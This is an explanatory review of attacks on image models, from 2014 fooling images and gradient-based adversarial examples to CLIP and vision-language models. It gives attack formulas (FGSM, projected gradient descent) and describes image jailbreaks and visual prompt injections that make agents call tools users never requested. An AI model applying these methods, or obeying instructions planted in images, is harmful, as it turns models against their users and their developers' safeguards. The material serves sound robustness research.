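# Fooling Images from Early Neural Networks to Multimodal Models and Agents

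## How image models work and the ways they can be fooled

A visual attack is an image created or altered to make a computer model give a wrong or unwanted output. The field took shape around 2014, when the usual target was an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced meaningless patterns that a well-known classifier labeled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Image models have since developed into vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and into agents, which click, buy or run code partly based on images. An agent that misreads a picture may spend its user's money, so it matters whether the old weakness has shrunk, stayed or moved to another part of these systems.

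### From pixels to probabilities

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier takes these numbers and outputs one score for each category, or class, on its list. Convolutional networks were the dominant classifiers from about 2012 to 2020. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) explains to Stanford students how they work. The first layer contains small filters. A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colors, for example, has 75 weights. The network slides the filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. A high sum means the filter's pattern is present there. For a 32-by-32 image, the sums form a 28-by-28 map.

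Negative sums become zero, and the maps from all the filters go to the next layer, which processes them like a new image. Pooling layers along the way shrink the maps. Filters in the first layer come to respond to edges and contrasting colors, and filters in later layers to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The last layers combine everything into the class scores. The filters are learned rather than designed by an engineer. Training adjusts their weights over many labeled pictures until the correct class tends to score highest. Since 2021, transformers, an architecture from language processing, have largely replaced convolutional networks in vision, but a transformer classifier also produces a list of class scores.

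The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Softmax is the function that turns them into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(s(c)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(N))]

where s(c) is the score of class c and N is the number of classes. In a later year of the same course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) work through a picture of a cat that gets scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum gives 13% for cat, 87% for car and almost nothing for frog, so the classifier is wrong at 87% confidence.

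The probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed classes, so a photograph of a teapot would still be divided among cat, car and frog. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three does not change the percentages. A picture that matches one class badly and the others worse can therefore get the same confidence as a picture that matches one class well.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) tested discarding any answer whose probability falls below a threshold, which would work if unfamiliar pictures spread probability evenly across the classes. The threshold helped somewhat with unfamiliar objects but did not solve the problem of fooling images. This is partly because, under the softmax formula, anyone constructing an image can raise one class's probability just by pushing the other scores down. Bendale and Boult replaced softmax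 with OpenMax, which uses the whole pattern of scores. A real photograph of a hammerhead also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales, and if those scores stay low, OpenMax moves probability to an extra "unknown" class. They report that OpenMax fails when an attacker turns one class into a close neighbor, such as a hammerhead into a great white.

### Gradients with respect to the image

Training a network and attacking one both rely on the gradient, which gives, for each adjustable number, how much the output would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights change. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) instead kept a trained classifier's weights fixed and changed the picture. They started with a blank picture and adjusted it to raise its score for a single class, with a penalty on large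 pixel values. They wanted to see what the network had learned about each class, not to attack it.

They also computed the gradient for ordinary photographs. Close to a given image I₀, the score of a class is roughly a linear function of the pixels,

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. A single backward pass through the network yields w for every pixel at once, and its largest entries mark the pixels where the smallest change moves the score most. Simonyan and colleagues used those entries to find where in a photograph the object was. An attacker can use them as a guide to which way to nudge each pixel. The approximation holds only near I₀, so attacks of this type usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

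### Images and captions in CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, does away with the fixed list of classes. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained both on 400 million images from the internet with the text that went with them. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 matching pairs, and training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and the vectors of the roughly one billion possible mismatches apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

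cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption written for each candidate class. It computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each caption, multiplies the similarities by a scale factor and applies softmax. This method reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. It matched the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled pictures, without using any of those pictures for training.

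The user now writes the list of captions, but softmax still divides all the confidence among them. The scale factor, which was learned during training and which OpenAI capped at 100, makes this worse. At that cap, if a picture's cosines with two captions are 0.25 and 0.20, both far from 1, softmax gives the first caption 99.3% of the confidence. CLIP also learned during training to recognize written text in images, though no one had built in that ability, and typographic attacks exploit it.

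### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

Most current vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, according to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). The encoder divides the picture into patches and computes vectors that represent them. The connector, often just a linear projection or a small two-layer network, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

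LLaVA-1.5 is about the simplest case. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes it as a direct bridge between CLIP's vision encoder and a language model, so the encoder's errors pass directly to the part that writes the answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors pass from the connector into the language model's context, where they are placed like the vectors of any other tokens. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, is slightly more complex. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one vector, and a second path that carries features from several layers of the encoder directly into layers of the language model.

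The model thus receives the picture in the same stream as the user's words, and nothing in this arrangement by itself marks a sentence in a photograph as text to describe rather than an instruction to follow. The computation from pixels to word probabilities is also differentiable, so someone who has the weights can compute the gradient of a chosen sentence's probability with respect to the pixels, as Simonyan and colleagues did for a class score.

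Some newer models, called "native" in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), learn from all types of data from the ground up rather than starting out as separate parts. The researchers trained 457 models to compare designs and found no inherent advantage in attaching a separate image encoder over feeding patches more or less directly into the main model. The direct method did better in small models. According to *More Than Seeing* (2026), the usual training method mixes image patches and words in one sequence, and the model learns by predicting the next token, with only the text predictions counting toward the training loss. The model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) has a single layer that converts patches into vectors and no pre-trained encoder.

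Some "native" models still have an encoder. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, whose developers trained a vision encoder from scratch, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which combines joint training with a dedicated encoder. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 learned from mixed text, images and video and also has an encoder. For attackers who prepare their images on a public encoder such as CLIP's, a model with its own encoder, or with none, is a less familiar target, though it is not necessarily safer.

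### Kinds of visual attack

Attacks on these systems differ in what the attacker changes and in what the attacker wants.

| Kind | What the attacker changes | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | Builds an image that people find meaningless or unrelated to the answer | A confident match to a class or caption | Static that a classifier labels "lion" |
| Adversarial image | Makes small, computed pixel changes to an ordinary image | A different output, while people see almost no difference | A hammerhead shark that a classifier labels "scuba diver" |
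| Typographic attack | Places written words in a scene | A wrong identification of what the scene shows | An apple with a note reading "iPod" |
| Image jailbreak | Pixels, words or the whole content of an image | Compliance with requests that safety training should refuse | One computed image that unlocks many harmful requests |
| Visual prompt injection | Plants instructions in an image or screen that someone else's model will process | Obedience to the attacker in place of the user | An image that triggers a calendar tool the user never asked for |

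The static is from Nguyen and colleagues, and the shark is from Bendale and Boult. The apple is from OpenAI's own tests of CLIP, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys the experiments on jailbreaks and injections. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that a single computed image can work as a broadly effective jailbreak, and Fu and colleagues (2023) used computed images to make a model call tools while the user's text was innocuous. Jailbreaks and injections differ mainly in that the person typing is usually an attacker trying to get past the developer's rules in a jailbreak, but is the victim in an injection.

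The kinds overlap because some names describe the image and others describe the result. Qi and colleagues' images, for example, are both adversarial images and jailbreaks. Written words in an image are a typographic attack if they name an object and a prompt injection if they contain an instruction, which an agent that takes screenshots may pick up from an ordinary web page. Fooling and adversarial images are easier to tell apart. According to Bendale and Boult, a fooling image is visually far from anything in the class the model matches it to, whereas an adversarial image looks just like a normal training picture of something else.

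Jain and colleagues avoid some of this by sorting attacks by the attacker's primary goal. Of the 65 works they tabulate, 20 try to make the model give wrong answers, 21 try to get around its safety training, and 14 try to control its behavior. Another 11 corrupt the model during training, which is a different problem. One work falls into two categories. They too concede that many attacks serve several goals.

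### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, as is usual with commercial models. Jain and colleagues also recognize a gray-box case, where the attacker knows one component, such as the vision encoder. White-box attacks typically succeed most often, and researchers use them to estimate the worst case. Of the 65 surveyed works, 36 assume black-box access.

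A black-box attacker doesn't have the target model's gradients but can compute the image on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target. The attack transfers if the image also fools the target. In an experiment that Jain and colleagues discuss, Dong and colleagues (2023) optimized images on surrogate vision encoders and got Google's Bard chatbot to describe them incorrectly.

For adversarial images, studies also fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. If δ is the list of changes, the usual condition is

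max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

A budget of 8/255 lets each color value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3%. Typographic attacks have no comparable limit, since anyone can see the note on the apple. "Small" therefore doesn't mean the same thing across the five kinds.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion for success, and these criteria vary considerably. An untargeted attack on a 1,000-class classifier succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack succeeds only with the label the attacker chose in advance. For a jailbreak, a person or, often, another model has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. If one study reports a 60% success rate and another reports 30%, readers may therefore be unable to tell from those rates which model is more robust.

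For each kind of attack, we can test whether the success rate fell over the past decade as models changed, whether it stayed the same, or whether the failure reappeared in another part of the system. A fall should count only if the attacker's access and budget and the criterion for success stayed the same, and if the attacker could prepare new images for the newer model. Otherwise, the rate may have fallen only because the weights are now secret. Reappearance is harder to detect because a test usually covers one kind of failure. A model might stop mistaking the apple for an iPod but still follow an instruction written on the same piece of paper. A benchmark of object labels would record that as progress.

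## Unrecognizable images that receive confident labels

Fooling images allow a fairly clean comparison between old and new models, because the original experiment needs only a classifier's confidence scores and anyone can rerun it on a newer system. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on two classifiers, AlexNet and LeNet. AlexNet, a convolutional network, had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its first answer was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, which was respectable in 2014, although better networks already existed. LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits from the 60,000 training images in the standard MNIST dataset, and it misread fewer than 1% of test digits.

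### Breeding a picture for every class

The search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that imitates natural selection. It stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step, it picks a stored image at random, makes random changes to a copy and checks the classifier's confidence in every class for that copy. The copy replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher. The algorithm therefore searches for all 1,000 classes at once, and altering the best "starfish" can produce a new best "baseball". The search is a black-box attack because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

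The results depend heavily on how the program stores a picture. Direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number and changes each one independently. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers. The resulting images look like television static. The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color. The program mutates this network, so one mutation can change the whole picture. For example, a sine function applied to the vertical coordinate gives repeating bands, and a Gaussian applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the left half mirror the right.

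Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped CPPNs would produce recognizable images. They had reason to expect this, because visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people bred CPPN images by selecting the ones they liked, had already produced many, and AlexNet's top label for these often matched the name people had given them. Some of the patterns from Nguyen and colleagues do resemble the target once the viewer knows the label, but most do not.

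In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced static that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence as a digit, with images for all ten digits. CPPN patterns needed only a few generations. Static was less effective on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence AlexNet gave static across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though it reached at least 99% for 45 of them. CPPN patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so its confidence scores did little to distinguish CPPN patterns from real photographs.

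The CPPN patterns usually contained some features of the class. The "starfish" had orange on blue, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated one motif, and when the researchers removed some copies, confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the network had learned small and medium-sized features of objects and not their overall structure, since extra pairs of ears ought to make an image look less like a fox.

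They also tried a white-box method, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and following the gradient of one class's probability, much as Simonyan and colleagues had done. Confidence reached 99.99%, and the images were again mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images easier to recognize and lowered average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier only has to learn boundaries between classes to estimate p(class | image), the probability of each class given the image. The region on the "lion" side of those boundaries may be far larger than the region that real photographs of lions occupy, and a point deep inside it gets high confidence even if no lion picture is nearby. A generative model would also estimate p(image), the probability of the image itself, and could discount the label when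 that probability is very low. The researchers could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

### Transfer and retraining

To test whether fooling images depend on accidents of one network's training, the researchers trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, the second ImageNet network gave 64.4% of the images the same top label as the first, but both were more than 99% confident about only 6.1%. For digits the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Transfer between architectures was weaker. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, and GoogLeNet gave it to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are still far above chance, since there are 1,000 possible labels.

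Combining networks did not prevent fooling images either. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks with different architectures and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, they had images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

Training digit networks to put fooling images in an extra class did not stop new images from fooling them. The researchers trained a new network with 6,000 fooling images, evolved fresh images against it, added some of those to the training set, and repeated this until they had a series of 15 networks. By then about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. Median confidence in the newly evolved images dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

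For ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 CPPN images in a 1,001st "fooling" class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The new network probably learned the style of CPPN images rather than the general idea of a meaningless picture. It also put 45 of 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder in the fooling class. Such a defense may not help against images from another generator.

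### The same search on newer classifiers

Eleven years later, in *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran the experiment on AlexNet and two later classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They kept the original search budgets of about 2,000 images per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for direct encoding.

They also added a much simpler attack, SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one color value of one random pixel to a random level, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class goes up. It repeats this 50,000 times for each class. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 classes.

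| Classifier | CPPN patterns | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures for the two older methods are close to those from 2014, so the replication seems sound. ResNet-50 resisted CPPN patterns better than AlexNet did. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three, was by far the easiest to fool with static. SPOOF changed less than 4% of the pixel values in its typical image, which leaves a nearly black picture with scattered dots. Its mean confidence was 75% for AlexNet and 80% for ResNet-50, against 99% for ViT-B/16, so the attack did poorly on a fair number of classes in the two convolutional networks, which the medians don't show.

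Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining test and concluded that retraining offers only limited protection. AlexNet's median confidence in CPPN patterns fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, whereas in 2014 retraining had brought the median down to 11.7%. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network, which may well explain the difference. Retraining the final layer did work against direct encoding on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6% with the larger budget used both times. SPOOF reached 99.7% on the same retrained network when given three times as many attempts as before.

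These results show that changing the architecture did not remove fooling images. They provide little evidence about the effect of more data, since all three classifiers learned from the same ImageNet collection.

### One image for ten captions

Nguyen and colleagues had a reason to think more data might help. Their patterns received the lowest confidence scores for cats and dogs, which have more classes in ImageNet, and therefore more images, than other kinds of object. The network may have overfitted less on these classes, in which case larger datasets would reduce the problem. Alternatively, a pattern that looks like one breed of spaniel may also raise the scores of other spaniel breeds, so that softmax splits the confidence among them. In that case, the benefit would come from having more classes rather than more images.

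CLIP offers a rough test, having learned from about 300 times as many images as AlexNet. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that CLIP would match to many captions at once. For their first test they took the titles and painters of ten famous artworks and searched for the image x that achieves

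max over x of [ min over k of cos(g(x), f(cₖ)) ]

where g(x) is CLIP's vector for the image and f(cₖ) is its vector for the k-th caption. In words, they maximized the lowest of the ten similarities. If they had maximized the average, the search could have settled on an image that matched three titles superbly and the rest badly. With the minimum, each step works on whichever caption currently fits worst.

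They ran the search in three ways. The first started from a random image and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps. The second evolved images in the compressed format used by the image generator Stable Diffusion, without using CLIP's weights. The third changed each pixel value of an existing picture by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. That limit is higher than in most attacks that make small pixel changes, and the result still looked like a picture of something.

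The *Mona Lisa* has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with a caption giving its title and painter. The gradient-made image scored 0.55 with that caption, the altered picture 0.45 and the black-box image 0.38. Across all ten captions, the gradient-made image never scored below 0.54, while no painting scored above 0.33 with its own title. The black-box image led by less, and for *Las Meninas* both it and the painting scored about 0.33. An image search engine that ranks by CLIP similarity would return the gradient-made image first for any of the ten titles. If softmax compared that image with the *Mona Lisa* at CLIP's scale factor of 100, the gap of 0.23 would give odds of e²³, or roughly ten billion to one, in favor of the gradient-made image.

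Freiberger and colleagues use the modality gap to explain how a meaningless image can score higher than the real painting. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its vector space, so even a well-matched pair usually has a similarity score of only about 0.3 out of a possible 1. They argue that this limit applies to natural images, and that an image unlike any photograph can exceed it.

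A single image vector can match many captions at once. If the vectors of ten captions were all at right angles to one another, a vector midway between them would have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each, which already equals the *Mona Lisa*'s match with its own title. If each pair of captions had a cosine of 0.23, the midway vector would reach √((1 + 9 × 0.23)/10), or about 0.55, with all ten. An image with such a vector need not exist, but the search found one that scored as high.

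Freiberger and colleagues tested the role of the modality gap by narrowing it. They computed the average image vector and the average text vector, then moved all image and text vectors part of the way toward each other along the line between the two averages. They chose a shift that preserved CLIP's accuracy as far as possible. Before the shift, a gradient-made fooling image built for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real test pictures in those classes. After the shift, the same image outscored only 3.2%, but a new image made for the shifted model outscored 63.2%. The modality gap thus appears to be a large part of the cause, though an attacker could still beat most real pictures after it was partly closed.

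The images also worked beyond the captions they were built for. The gradient-made image for 25 classes outscored, on average, 87.3% of the real pictures in the 975 classes left out of the search. A version built for half of the terms under "dog" or "musical instrument" did almost as well on most of the other half. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same general type, were also vulnerable, and a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable. Fooling images persisted despite hundreds of times more training data than AlexNet had, though the comparison is loose because CLIP differs from AlexNet in much more than data and a cosine is not a class probability.

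### Models that can decline to answer

Unlike AlexNet, a vision-language model can say that it does not recognize anything, but early models seldom did. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) gave GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur or compression, and asked for an answer with a confidence level. GPT-4V was 95% confident that a sheep had a tag on its ear. With some noise added, it was equally confident that there was nothing unusual on the sheep. Stated confidence generally stayed fairly stable while accuracy fell, although the models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe. There were only 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones, and all three models are now old.

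Vision language models can label noisy images much more accurately when the prompt allows them to decline. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked six models to sort noisy photographs into ten everyday categories, first with a plain instruction and then with an added sentence that allowed the answer "unknown". Under the plain instruction, Llama 3.2 11B labeled a very noisy cat "dog", while Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied unprompted that none of the categories applied. With the added sentence, all the models answered "unknown" for that image. Over 1,000 images, accuracy under the plain instruction dropped as noise increased. When allowed to decline, the models rejected more of the noisier images and were right much more often about the ones they did label.

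Wang and Nalisnick also mixed 1,800 clear photographs that belonged to the ten categories with 1,200 that did not. Unlike AlexNet, all six models could answer "unknown". Llama 3.2 11B rejected 71.8% of the photographs outside the categories and Qwen2.5 72B rejected 98.6%, and at least 96% of each model's rejections were correct.

How much permission to decline helps depends on the subject, however. In another test, the models had to sort heart traces (ECGs) into normal and abnormal and reject random line drawings. GPT-4o-mini rejected every drawing, but it also rejected nearly 90% of the genuine traces, so only 36% of its rejections were drawings. Permission to decline hardly helped on galaxy photographs. Wang and Nalisnick tested for uncertainty by having a model describe the same image 20 times and measuring how much the descriptions varied. The descriptions varied more for noisier everyday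 photographs, but not for galaxies that human volunteers disagreed about. A model may need to be fairly competent in a subject before it can detect that an image is unclear.

More recent models still answer too readily when nobody invites them to decline. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested 16 models on 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics problems. In one member of a pair, the video shows the outcome. In the other, a wall hides it, or the video stops while the outcome is still unpredictable, or the video is intact and the question itself has no answer. Their score is

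accuracy × max(0, A − F)

where accuracy refers to the answerable problems, A is the share of unanswerable problems on which the model abstains, and F is the share of answerable ones on which it abstains by mistake. A model that always declines scores 0, and so does one that never does.

When the prompt did not mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 0.292, and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable problems. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort abstained on 10%. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5's abstention rate rose to 57% and the best overall score rose to 0.568. The averages slightly overstate how well the models do, because some questions contain a false premise that is obvious from the wording alone. On the videos that stop early, GPT-5 Pro abstained in 0.4% of cases under the plain prompt. Pramono and colleagues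 examined samples of the unsupported answers from six models and found that 87% to 99% described something that was not in the video.

The models' internal activations often distinguished unanswerable problems from answerable ones. Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, on one set of problems and tested them on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best probe ranked an unanswerable problem above an answerable one 91% of the time and the weakest did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each test after seeing the results, but they held up when the researchers kept only the unanswerable problems that the model had answered anyway.

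Next they added the direction that separates the two kinds of problem to the model's activations while it wrote its answer. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", abstention on answerable problems rose from 11% to 54%. Under the plain prompt, it rose from 0% to 1%. In this model, the information was present and could affect the answer, but the plain prompt kept the model from answering "I don't know". The prompt had a weaker effect in Gemma 4 E4B and none in LLaVA-Video-7B.

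Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a similar idea to improve abstention in LLaVA-1.6. They strengthened internal features that were more active when the model correctly declined to answer and weakened those that were more active when it answered correctly. On a benchmark of unanswerable questions about images, this gave a better balance between answering and declining than methods that discard low-confidence answers. The gains were more limited when the right answer was missing from the list of options. That is close to AlexNet's situation in 2014, when none of its 1,000 labels fitted the picture.

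A model's wrong answer may also depend little on the image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question asked about. On 40% to 97% of the samples, depending on the model and benchmark, the probabilities for the next word barely changed. Zhang then applied probes to the vision encoders of six models on 83 such samples. The probes distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. This contrast is partly expected, because Zhang chose the 83 samples for the blur's small effect on one of the six models, and because the rest of an image sometimes contains enough information to answer. Even so, a model that names an object in pure noise may be guessing from the wording of the question.

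### No direct repeat on a vision-language model

All of these abstention tests are passive, meaning that the researchers counted errors on noise, blur, off-list photographs or incomplete videos that nobody had tuned against the model. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the classifier's own scores to search for images it would get wrong, and searching this way can make a large difference. In the CLIP experiment, random noise scored 0.18 with the *Mona Lisa*'s title, while the optimized image scored 0.55. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 98.6% of the 1,200 outsiders but still labeled about 17, and an attacker could start from any of them.

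No published experiment seems to have repeated the 2014 search on a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because nobody has shown whether a model that is allowed to decline would still do so when an image is optimized to make it answer. The experiment would not be hard to set up. With an open model, researchers could adjust an image to raise the probability of a chosen answer, such as "lion", under a prompt that allows "unknown". They would need people to confirm that they see no lion, and a blank image to check whether the model says "lion" whatever it is shown. Success seems plausible, because the image jailbreaks of Qi and colleagues show that optimized pixels can change what such a model writes. But those jailbreaks made models comply with requests, which doesn't show that static can make a model confidently name an object.

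The closest experiment comes from research on creativity. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of human visitors. In each session the model chose parents from 15 CPPN images at a time, and after 20 generations it published one image with a title. When the researchers prompted the model with up to 1,000 different personalities, uninterpretable and mostly gray patterns came to make up 10% to 20% of the published images. When they used two smaller Qwen3-VL models, the images degenerated entirely into noise.

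Earle and colleagues liken the patterns to adversarial attacks and cite the 2014 paper. The resemblance is suggestive at best, because the models were selecting preferred images, and nobody measured how confidently they would have named an object in them. Earle and colleagues propose having a model caption each pattern many times to see whether it gives the same description every time.

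## Small pixel changes that alter what a model sees

Adversarial images, unlike fooling images, have been tested on many recent vision-language models. The reported success rates are high, but they depend heavily on how large a change researchers allowed and what they counted as success.

### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a label of their choice. In symbols, they wanted to

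minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

where x is the original image, r is the list of pixel changes, f(x + r) is the classifier's label for the altered image and l is the chosen label. Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network. They instead minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss, a number that falls as the network comes closer to answering l. This needs gradients, so it is a white-box attack.

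"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" reports that small pixel changes caused a misclassification for every image tried. AlexNet labeled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked the same as before. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. On handwritten digits, changes computed to fool a classifier reduced its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the adversarial images around a picture lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits.

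They also tested images made for one network on other networks. Two digit classifiers that differed only in the width of their layers misread 6.6% and 20.3% of the images made for each other, while somewhat stronger random noise fooled neither. Some images also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. The transfer rates were probably low because each image was changed just enough to fool its own network. Later attacks on commercial models use their whole perturbation budget and transfer at much higher rates.

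### How small changes add up

Early explanations blamed the complicated, nonlinear shape of the functions that deep networks compute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

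Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker should raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then raises the score, and none cancels another. The total shift is

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

or εmn, if m is the average size of a weight. The budget limits ε but not n, the number of inputs.

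A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, the score shifts by about 4.7. Under softmax, raising one class's score by 4.7 relative to another's multiplies the odds between them by about 110. Now suppose that someone moves each input by the same 8/255 but flips a coin for the direction. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is εm√n, or about 0.012. The computed change is therefore 388 times as large as a typical random one, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. (The comparison between image sizes is less certain, since weights may get smaller as the number of inputs grows.)

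For an exactly linear classifier, this is the most damaging change possible within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. That is a large budget, but the digits are essentially black and white, and people can still read them easily.

Deep networks are not linear overall. Close to a given image, however, the gradient acts like a list of weights, as in Simonyan and colleagues' approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

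δ = ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J(x, y) is the network's loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. With ε at 0.25, this change made a more complex digit network misread 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A version trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misread 86.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, a convolutional network got 87% wrong with ε at 0.1.

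### From one step to many

Increasing the pixel-change budget hardly strengthens the one-step attack, whereas against a linear model the attack would keep getting stronger. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that it produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets between 2 and 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Larger budgets presumably add little because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide farther away.

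*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many deep networks divide the space of possible inputs into a great number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation held literally, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the paper's tests they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear argument still explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks, and there are competing explanations.

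The practical solution was to take many small steps. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Kurakin and colleagues extended the method in 2016 to repeated steps and to labels chosen by the attacker. The standard form is projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) ]

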